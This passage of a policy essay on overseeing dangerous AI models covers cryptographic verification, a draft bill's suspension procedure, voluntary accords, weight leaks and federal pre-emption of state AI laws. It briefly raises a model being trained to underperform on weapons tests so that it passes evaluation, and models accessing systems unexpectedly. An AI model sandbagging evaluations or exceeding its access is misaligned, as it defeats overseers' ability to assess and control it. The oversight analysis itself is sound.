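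Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its design. Neutron beams pass through the warhead to a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector, and the agreed total is 1,000. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, and loads each of the others so that it would also reach 1,000. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that adds only 250 counts to the first detector produces a reading of 950. To stop the owner from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which prepared set to use on the item under test and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine.

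The method works because warheads of one type are nearly identical, so the inspector has something to compare them with. Dangerous AI models have no such standard example, because two models could give the same help with a weapon and have entirely different weights.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the chip's owner cannot read, and issues a signed statement of what it ran. A company could put its model's weights into the sealed area, and the overseer could add secret test questions. Only "pass" or "fail" would come out, so the overseer would not see the weights and the company could not train on the questions. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers might eventually let customers prove detailed facts about their work this way, but that it needed further research. The overseer would also need proof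 that the company had submitted the model it was actually using, and had not first trained it to do badly on weapons questions.

Simpler cryptography could establish when a company knew something. On the day of a discovery, the company would compute a short digital fingerprint of its written findings and send only that to the overseer. The fingerprint would not reveal the text, but if the company later disclosed the document, anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. Anthropic and OpenAI could have used this method to prove when they made their discoveries without publishing them at the time. The method would not help if a company never sent a fingerprint.

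These methods hide information, but they cannot make a poor test accurate. With the test in the example, the sealed computers would report "fail" for about 109 of the 1,000 models, 99 of them harmless. To show that their models were harmless, developers would have to let inspectors see the answers, and perhaps the training data and weights that the sealed system was supposed to protect. A better test that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless models would reduce the number of close inspections from 109 to about 19, so improving the tests might protect more privacy than improving the seals.

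## What can the overseer do once the trigger is met?

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and an evaluator's test correctly finds that the model can break into electricity companies' control systems and shut down much of the national grid. The company's engineers already use the model every day. Someone has to decide whether to stop the release and whether the engineers may keep using it, and the only evidence so far is one evaluator's report.

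The draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to American lawmakers contains a procedure for cases like this. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) and TechSpot summarise its terms.

### From finding to court order

Under the draft, independent evaluators from a register kept by the Department of Commerce periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The company may pay the evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

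An evaluator that finds an imminent threat must inform Commerce within 72 hours. According to TechSpot, the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that saw the grid result on the third day of a four-week assessment could therefore withhold it from the government for another four weeks without breaking the rule.

The threat must also be large enough. The draft uses roughly California's thresholds for casualties and damage, and a cyberattack is one of its three permitted causes. The December 2015 hack that cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours would probably not qualify. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario affected about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Much of that was lost business, so if the draft counts only property damage, as California's law does,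 the company's lawyers could argue that even a blackout on this scale falls short.

They could also argue about the word "imminent", which The News International includes in its account of the test. A model that could disable a grid is dangerous, but perhaps nobody plans to use it that way. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court read "imminent" to require a threat that exists now, even if its effects come later. On that reading, a model days from release could count. If a judge wanted evidence of an actual plot, the government would usually act too late.

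Commerce has to take the evidence to a judge of the federal district court in Washington, who decides whether to suspend the model. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for grid security, could only try to persuade Commerce to act. Neither account mentions a deadline for Commerce or the judge.

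Both accounts also omit the standard of proof. In most American civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If Commerce had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose many cases in which the decision rule favours blocking, since that rule can justify a block at a probability well below 1 per cent. But Commerce might only have to show that a material risk exists, and a judge can be confident that a small risk exists, just as an engineer may be 95 per cent sure that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing this year. The bill needs to specify whether Commerce must prove a probable catastrophe or only a material risk.

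Courts can move fairly quickly. According to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026), Anthropic sued the government on 9 March 2026 over measures that included a government-wide ban on its technology, and a federal judge in California blocked them on 26 March. If Commerce spent a week checking the evaluator's report and the judge then took the same 17 days, the order against the grid model would come 27 days after the assessment ended. Under ordinary court rules, a judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so. It normally lasts up to 14 days, but the judge can extend it.

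Either side could then appeal. MeriTalk reports that in Anthropic's dispute with the government, the California judge ruled for the company, while a panel of appeal judges in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions on it. Anthropic's draft reduces the chance of such a split by sending every case to one court. It does less about delay, because if the judge refuses to suspend the grid model, the company could release it while Commerce appeals.

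The evaluator, Commerce and the judge must each agree in turn before a model is suspended. Suppose each recognises a real danger 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure then stops 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of dangerous models. If each also mistakes a harmless model for a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time, the procedure suspends only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of harmless models. The draft therefore protects companies from false alarms much better than it protects the public from missed dangers.

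If the evaluator wrongly flags a model as dangerous, the company has every reason to object. It might tell the judge, for example, that the evaluator's simulated grid lacks the manual switches that real engineers would use to restore power. Nobody has the same incentive to object if the evaluator wrongly clears the model. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which a company spokesperson described as the basis of the bill, includes an option that would make such errors harder to correct. Under this option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk, but only on listed violations, such as missing tests, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or evaluator. Officials who thought the evaluator had simply made a mistake would have no grounds to act. This would restrain an agency that wanted to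 punish a company it disliked, but it would also make oversight depend heavily on evaluators whom the companies pay.

### Stopping the model before the hearing

For imminent risks, Anthropic's framework suggests another option: a provisional remedy that takes effect before court review and lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. Whether this is a good idea depends on how likely the finding is to be right and how much harm each day of delay would do.

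Suppose the grid model is already on sale. If the finding is right, each day carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion blackout, an expected loss of $100 million a day. If the finding is wrong, each day of suspension costs customers and the company $50 million. With q as the probability that the finding is right, suspending the model until the hearing is better when

100q > 50(1 − q), which rearranges to q > 1/3.

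In the earlier example, about 9 per cent of single alarms were real, too few to justify a suspension. When two independent tests both raised an alarm, the alarm was real nearly half the time, which is enough to justify one. Delay usually costs less for an unreleased model. If holding it back costs $10 million a day, the required probability that the alarm is real drops to about 9 per cent, so a single alarm is almost enough.

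Senate negotiators discussed a bill that might have let the government act first. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that they aimed to let the government block the release of certain models deemed unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published the bill's text. If the block came first, the grid model would stay off the market during the dispute, so delay would hurt the company instead of the public.

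The senators also considered requiring the developer to produce the evidence. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. Asking the developer for proof makes sense because it knows most about the model, but it cannot prove that the model will never help anyone attack a grid. Much would depend on what counted as "reasonable", which Reuters could not determine. The talks were at a standstill by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign such a bill.

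An agency has acted first in one real case. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so American users lost access too. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

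The order was fast, but it is much less clear that it was right. Anthropic argued that the cybersecurity concern was less serious than officials claimed, and its chief executive reportedly thought it came from a misunderstanding, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Officials relied on export control law, a use that Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a de facto licensing regime. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them. A company that had sued on the first day and waited as long for a ruling as Anthropic did in March would have won about one day before the restrictions ended.

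The March case is also a reason to involve a judge. The judge in that case found that the government appeared to be punishing Anthropic for refusing to remove safety restrictions from its model, although officials had cited national security. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports a later ruling that the punishment was unconstitutional. Officials who can suspend any model by citing national security can use that power against a critic. A provisional order that a judge must confirm within, say, two weeks would limit this abuse and still stop the grid model on the day of the finding.

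### The engineers who already use it

Blocking a release still leaves a copy of the model inside the company. Engineers there may be running thousands of agents based on the grid model, with access to the internet and the company's code. A thief or a disloyal employee could also copy the model. TechSpot describes a court order that stops a model's release, while The News International writes that the government could prohibit a model's "release or usage". The ban on other agencies suspending internal use suggests that the drafters considered such suspensions, but it does not show that the judge could order one.

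Even if the judge could impose a total ban, it might be a mistake. A model that can find a way into a utility's control systems can also help the utility find the weak points and repair them. A better order might disconnect the model from the internet, limit access to a few named people, and let them work with grid operators. The weights would remain on the company's servers, so the order would also need to cover their security. Deleting the weights would remove the security risk, but it would also destroy the best tool for the repairs, and the company could probably train a similar model.

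### When the company decides for itself

As of December 2026, the US government's main arrangement with the leading AI companies is voluntary. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to several. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by then.

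The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is relevant to the engineers' copy of the grid model. But an auditor who discovered what the model could do would report to a company that had promised to listen but would itself decide what to do next. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

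Other arrangements have the same gap. A June executive order lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to Newsday. OpenAI has proposed outside evaluation in which the evaluator cannot block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

A company might well hold back the grid model anyway. Its managers do not want to cause a blackout, and its insurers, investors and customers would be furious if they learned it had ignored a warning. These pressures are weakest when a rival is about to release a similar model and the auditor's finding is secret.

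| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | On what proof | A model in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Perhaps four weeks, or days with an emergency order | An imminent threat of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Other agencies cannot suspend it, and the judge's power is unclear |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to a court challenge | Possibly at once | That the model is "unsafe", which negotiators had not defined | Reports mention only releases |
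| Order of June 2026 | Commerce | At once | Commerce's own view of national security | The wording covered any foreign user |
| White House Accord | The company | Whenever it chooses | Whatever persuades its managers | The company's team and auditor monitor it |

The Accord deters companies only through embarrassment, while a court order carries penalties for contempt. But both work only if the company still controls the dangerous capability.

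### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, visits to weapons plants and conversations with scientists, without access to secret documents. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret even if someone works it out independently. The government asked a federal court to stop the article.

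Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

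*The Progressive* obeyed the injunction and appealed. Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case, described the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

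The order had stopped the people it named, but it did not bind Hansen or the newspaper that printed his letter. Officials also gave the secret a great deal of publicity by going to court, and they had indirectly confirmed that Morland was close to the truth. A minimal overseer would face the same difficulty with a short method that outsiders can reconstruct. Publishing its reasons for an order would help outsiders work out the method, but judges and the public cannot easily check reasons that are kept secret.

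No catastrophe followed, mainly because knowing how a hydrogen bomb works is a small part of building one. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so governments could still deter a would-be builder by watching for fissile material and the plants that make it. An attacker using the grid method might need only a computer, so deterrence would have to rely on catching people before or after an attack.

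An order that holds for six months can still be very useful. Suppose utilities repair 5 per cent of their remaining vulnerable systems each week. After 26 weeks, about 26 per cent of the systems (0.95²⁶) would still be vulnerable. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI, according to Axios. If he was right, and Chinese developers released a similar model when they caught up, stopping the American one would give utilities about six months. The order would then be useful mainly if somebody used the delay to repair the grid.

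### Once the weights are public

The same problem is worse with published weights, because anyone who downloads the grid model gets a working tool and can remove its safeguards, while readers of Morland's article got only an explanation.

In 2023, Meta learned how hard it is to recall a model's weights. In February it gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. The leak did little harm because LLaMA was not a catastrophic model. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but users kept sharing the weights. A court order would have had the same problem, because it can bind a website or a known user but not an unknown number of people with copies on their own computers.

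An overseer therefore has to act between the discovery and the publication. Under Anthropic's draft, it could easily fail to do so. If the company planned to publish the grid model's weights a week after the assessment, Commerce would have to read the report, prepare a case and obtain an emergency order within seven days. One lost appeal or slow official would make the rest of the procedure pointless. Requiring a pause that starts automatically when an evaluator reports a danger would make sense, at least for weights.

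American courts might resist such a rule. They strongly presume that orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional, and some have treated computer code as a form of speech. It is unsettled whether the billions of numbers in a trained model also count as speech. The government could argue that most people cannot read anything in them, but it could have made much the same argument about software.

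After publication, the overseer can still ask hosting sites to remove copies and computing providers to refuse to run the model. This would stop casual users, and would be more effective for a very large model that few people can run at home. The overseer can also fine the publisher. Open publication is easy to detect, so a fine slightly larger than the company's gain could deter it, far less than would be needed to deter a company from concealing a discovery. But fines would do little to deter an anonymous leaker, a bankrupt start-up or a laboratory in a country that refuses to enforce them. In those cases, the overseer has to rely on deterring the people who use the model and on repairing whatever the model can be used to attack.

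### Giving orders to companies but not to states

The overseer in the grid case would want help from local governments. American states regulate local electricity companies and employ most of the country's police. But under the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering rule, Congress cannot order states to carry out federal policy.

The rule comes mainly from three cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), Congress had told the states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste or take ownership of it. The Court struck down that choice because both options amounted to an order from Congress. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress had required local police chiefs to run background checks on prospective handgun buyers. The Court held that Congress could not conscript a state's officers any more than its legislature. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*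 (2018), Congress had forbidden states to authorise betting on sports. The Court held that telling a legislature what it may not enact is also commandeering.

One reason for the rule is accountability. If Congress could make state officials enforce an unpopular federal law, voters might blame those officials, and Congress would avoid both the blame and the cost. The rule applies however good the federal purpose is. In *Printz*, the Court refused to weigh the benefits of the background checks against the intrusion on the states.

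Congress can still regulate people and companies directly. It could ban the company from releasing the grid model anywhere in the country, but it could not order Ohio's legislature to pass the ban or Ohio's police to enforce it. It could also regulate a laboratory at a state university through a law that applied equally to private laboratories, since the Supreme Court upheld a law of that kind in *Reno v. Condon* (2000). And it can offer states money in return for their help, as long as the offer is not so large that they have no real choice.

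Existing law allows direct action on the grid. Since 2015, the Secretary of Energy has been able to order power companies to take emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency. Each order lasts up to 15 days unless the secretary renews it. These orders would let the federal government protect the grid without giving orders to any state or suspending the model.

The European Union, by contrast, regularly adopts directives, laws that set a result and require each member state to pass its own legislation to achieve it. If a state fails to do so, the European Commission can take it to court and ask for fines. States commonly have about two years to put a directive into national law, which is far too long when a model is about to be released.

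An overseer that acts directly moves faster, but it needs its own investigators, technical staff and lawyers. Even a narrow legal power could therefore require a fairly large organisation. This is manageable when a few companies train the most capable models, but much harder when thousands of people can do the dangerous thing. For example, cannabis remained illegal under US federal law while many states legalised it, and the federal government had far too few agents to replace the local police. Prison and fines could deter the managers of a large AI company even if the local governor sympathised with them, but they would deter a small biology laboratory much less if state officers refused to look for it.

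### Punishing a great power

Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 15 (1787) that the main defect of America's first union was that it made laws for states instead of individuals. A court can send an officer to arrest a person who disobeys, but a union can compel a disobedient government only by something close to war. Congress largely solved this problem by acting directly on individuals. An overseer under a treaty usually cannot do this, because the member states control the police, the courts and the borders.

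Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his country's plan for atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan took the idea of an international authority from the Acheson-Lilienthal report and added swift and certain punishment for violations. These would include possessing an atomic bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the authority's plants. Each permanent member of the Security Council could normally veto action against itself or a friend. Baruch wanted to end that right in atomic cases: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

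Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. It would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and it would leave the veto unchanged. American allies had a large majority in the United Nations in 1946, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American approach could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

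The negotiations failed for other reasons besides the dispute over the veto. Stalin already had an urgent bomb programme and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. The United States planned to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and it tested two more in the Pacific during the negotiations. An agreement might well have been impossible even without Baruch's demand. But Dean Acheson had a good argument that the demand would make Soviet acceptance less likely without strengthening the treaty. If a great power built a bomb illegally, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier.

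Suppose a violation would do the other members 40 units of harm. Punishing a small state would do them only 5, so they have reason to punish it, and the small state has reason to believe they will. Punishing a great power would mean a war that does them 100. They would be better off accepting the violation, and the great power knows this whether or not it has a veto. Abolishing the veto matters most when a great power protects a smaller offender. For example, in March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions against North Korea.

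The overseer would still have some deterrents against a great power. The members could agree in advance on measures that would harm them less than a war, such as refusing to sell it advanced chips or cutting its laboratories off from foreign data centres. If each measure did the members 10 units of harm in the example, the threat would be believable, although a determined government might put up with the measures. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied mainly on warning. If a country seized the authority's plants on its territory, the others would know at once, and would have their own plants and perhaps a year or more to respond. With AI the warning may be much shorter, since a state that already has a capable model and enough chips might only need to stop cooperating.

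Rivals might also threaten to sabotage a forbidden project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to use this threat to deter one another from trying to dominate through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. This approach needs no Security Council vote, but it does require good intelligence about which data centre to attack and a target that does not treat the attack as the start of a war. A false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

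## What happens to the risks the overseer leaves alone?

A national overseer that could suspend the grid model would have no power over software that marks women down in job applications. The law that creates the overseer has to settle who does. It could leave hiring software to the states, which might regulate it strictly, loosely or not at all. Or it could forbid the states to regulate AI, in which case nobody could act. The overseer covers the same short list of risks in both cases, but only the first allows states to protect people from the others.

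### Floors, ceilings and whole fields

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of 15 days. If that deadline is a floor, states may set stricter ones, so Illinois keeps its 72 hours. If it is a ceiling, no state may demand more, and Illinois has to give companies 15 days. Congress could also take over the whole field of incident reporting, which lawyers call field pre-emption. Illinois would then lose its deadline and its other rules on incident reporting, even those on matters the federal law doesn't address. Courts sometimes infer field pre-emption from how extensive federal regulation is, even if Congress never mentioned state law.

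Nuclear power shows what states can still do when a field is reserved for the federal government. Around 1970 Minnesota tried to impose much stricter limits on a new nuclear plant's radioactive releases than the federal government did. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that only the federal government could set such limits. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court let California refuse new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. California's stated reason was economic, since a plant with nowhere to put its spent fuel might have to close. Whether a state can act may therefore depend on its reason for acting. If an overseer had exclusive power over catastrophic AI risk, a state could perhaps restrict a data centre because of electricity prices, but not because of bioweapons.

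The earlier example of two states with different tastes for strictness gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether the centre sets a floor or a ceiling. With a modest spillover, where the best levels were 3 and 7, a central floor of 3 cut the total loss from 2 to 1. If the centre makes 3 a ceiling instead, the lax state stays at 2, the strict state has to come down from 6 to 3, and the total loss rises to 1 + 16, or 17.

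The most extreme American proposal was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly all state laws aimed at AI, with no federal rules to replace them. It would have left both the federal government and the states with very little to do. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025. Supporters later shortened it to five years and tied it to broadband funding, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) contrasts it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also removed rules without replacing them. That law stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, but left in place their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else.

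### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would have turned the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into national ones for large frontier developers. In return, states would have lost the power to make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This preemption, which would have lasted three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), drew the most attention.

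The word "any" made the ban much wider than the federal duties. For example, California requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have displaced that law and kept transparency duties only for frontier developers, so nobody could have required a summary from a small company. The sponsors wanted this because they thought the Californian rule burdened start-ups and open-source developers. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, along with general laws such as those on civil rights and privacy.

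Use is hard to separate from development, though. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to consider what a state law did rather than what its drafters called it. He cited a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pig meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might have struck down a state rule about hiring software if developers could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock called the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had publicly proposed, but thought the whole draft would do more harm than good. He would have accepted robust federal rules that displaced only the state laws on the same subjects.

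The sponsors moved a long way towards that in July. Their new bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could regulate hiring software again, including its development. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office still presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

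In other respects, the July bill restricts the states more. Its ban has no expiry date, whereas the June ban would have expired after three years. Illinois would lose its 72-hour deadline. The word "new" makes it unclear whether California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is already law, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws the clause targets.

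Incident reporting also has a gap. The clause that restricts states covers incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duty to report covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a thief stole a small distilled model that gives serious help with weapons, the Act would not require its developer to report the theft, and a state probably could not require it either. The gap would tend to widen, because the Act lets officials raise the computation threshold but not lower it, while developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

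The three areas do not include orders to stop a model. The bill gives the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend models and forbids other federal officials to act outside it, but that prohibition does not mention the states. Governor Newsom's proposed shutdown authority might therefore survive, unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal scheme. If it survived, California could shut down a model even though it could not require the developer to report an incident.

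States would keep one important role, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. Trahan's office defended the same arrangement in the June draft by pointing out that the federal government would not be a single point of failure, as Bostrom worries a global authority could be. State enforcement helps if Washington neglects to enforce a good rule, but it doesn't fix a bad rule or cover a danger that the rule omits.

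Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill would still displace state safeguards. The same dispute arose in the Senate in September over the draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, which would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported. Shortly before the talks stalled, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

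House proposals in November would leave stronger state laws in place. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The same day, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

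| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks nearly all laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Blocks laws specifically regulating the development of any model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | No expiry date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws, on terms nobody published | Not reported |
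| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline, November 2026 | Keeps stronger state laws | Not applicable |

### Should California decide for Ohio?

The best case for a ceiling rests on the fact that developers train one model for everyone. *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* compares this with pig farming. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. A farmer can build roomier pens for the Californian market and keep the other pens as they are. A company cannot sensibly train a second frontier model for California, because each training run may take months and cost a great deal. If California changes how companies train models, it also changes the product in Ohio, where people cannot vote out California's legislators.

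Frazier finds the same complaint in the founding of the United States. New York once charged fees on ships bound for its neighbours' ports, and the Constitution's drafters wanted to stop large states from exploiting small ones in this way. He concludes that the national government should have sole authority over the development of frontier models, and states should regulate their use. The White House takes a similar view, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" in its framework, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

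The two-state example can represent Frazier's point. Without the safety spillover, the best levels are the ones the states prefer, 2 and 6. If companies can make only one version of the product, the stricter state's rule applies everywhere. The lax state then gets 6 when it wanted 2, for a loss of 16. Under a national compromise of 4, the two states' combined loss would be only 8. A ceiling can therefore be the better arrangement when a single product has to meet every state's rules.

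That reasoning applies to laws that change the model, and much less to SB 53, which mainly requires a company to publish its safety framework and report incidents. A company can do both without changing how it trains its models. An early version of New York's law came closer to what Frazier fears, because it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster.

The argument from consent also applies when a state chooses not to regulate. Californians have no vote in Texas, so if Texas lets a company release the weapon-capable model, Texans have made a decision for California. This supports national rules on catastrophic capabilities, but it doesn't justify having no rules. Frazier rejects the idea that states may step in when the federal government has not acted on a national issue. Under his view, nobody would regulate frontier development while Congress argues.

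Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, would rather let states legislate first and have Congress override particular kinds of state law once they prove harmful. He agrees that frontier development is largely a matter for the federal government, but he objects to deciding the boundary between federal and state authority in advance. Americans began wiring their homes for electricity in the 1880s, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers. Alternating current later carried power across state lines, and in 1935 Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation and left retail sales to the states. A moratorium on state electricity laws in the early years would have left the federal government to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

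Bullock concludes from this history that Congress should displace only the kinds of state law that its own policy replaces, unless it has specifically decided that nobody should regulate a well-understood matter, as it did with air fares. He also thinks any ban on state regulation should be short. Even three years may be too long for AI, he argues, since he was writing in November 2025 and ChatGPT did not exist three years earlier.

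### What Congress did with earlier technologies

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment find that Congress has generally displaced state laws on new technologies for one of three reasons: state rules conflicted in a national market, one state was about to impose its preferences on the rest, or the subject needed expertise that only the federal government could assemble.

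Cars are an example of the first. California limited exhaust emissions in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Manufacturers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones, so manufacturers faced at most two standards. Food companies sought a national law on nutrition labels because they, too, feared that state rules would multiply. Congress wrote strict rules, which the states could enforce but not change, much as the FRONTIER Act proposes for AI.

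Vermont was the clearest case of an outlier. In 2014 it passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Experts broadly agreed that such food carried no extra risk, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a weaker national standard that displaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that pre-emption is justified only if an outlier state's rule is also poor and likely to spread.

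On this evidence, Frazier is right that the federal government should eventually regulate frontier development. Fu and Phillips-Robins call frontier development the strongest case for federal regulation, because the market is national and federal agencies have expertise in weapons that states lack. But Congress has usually waited for real conflict among the states before acting, and in September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins found little. State laws have converged somewhat since then. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophe in nearly identical terms, and Colorado has replaced its broad law on algorithmic discrimination, which was the main outlier, with a lighter one.

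The history also counts against a federal ban on state AI laws that puts no federal rules in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that under Supreme Court doctrine Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field. It must also regulate private actors, the same principle that decided *Murphy*, the sports betting case. But the Court has interpreted this requirement generously. It accepts the airline law because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares, so a careful drafter could perhaps write an AI moratorium in the same form.

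Bullock's account fits cars, food labels and electricity very well. It fits nuclear power, the closest precedent for a catastrophic capability, less well, because Congress started with federal control and later handed some powers to the states. Congress made atomic energy a federal monopoly in 1946, before any state had a nuclear industry to regulate. It didn't let states begin to take over the licensing of some radioactive materials until 1959.

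The difference is easy to justify, because a clumsy state labelling law costs companies money until Congress repairs it, while a missing rule on weapon-capable models may lead to a catastrophe if every level of government waits to see whether it matters. A minimal overseer could therefore follow the nuclear pattern for the few capabilities on its list and Bullock's pattern for everything else. Even for the listed capabilities, a federal minimum that states can exceed would usually be safer than a federal maximum, since a state may catch a danger the overseer misses. Where a strict state rule would change the model for the whole country, Congress could displace that rule by name.

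### Harms that never meet the trigger

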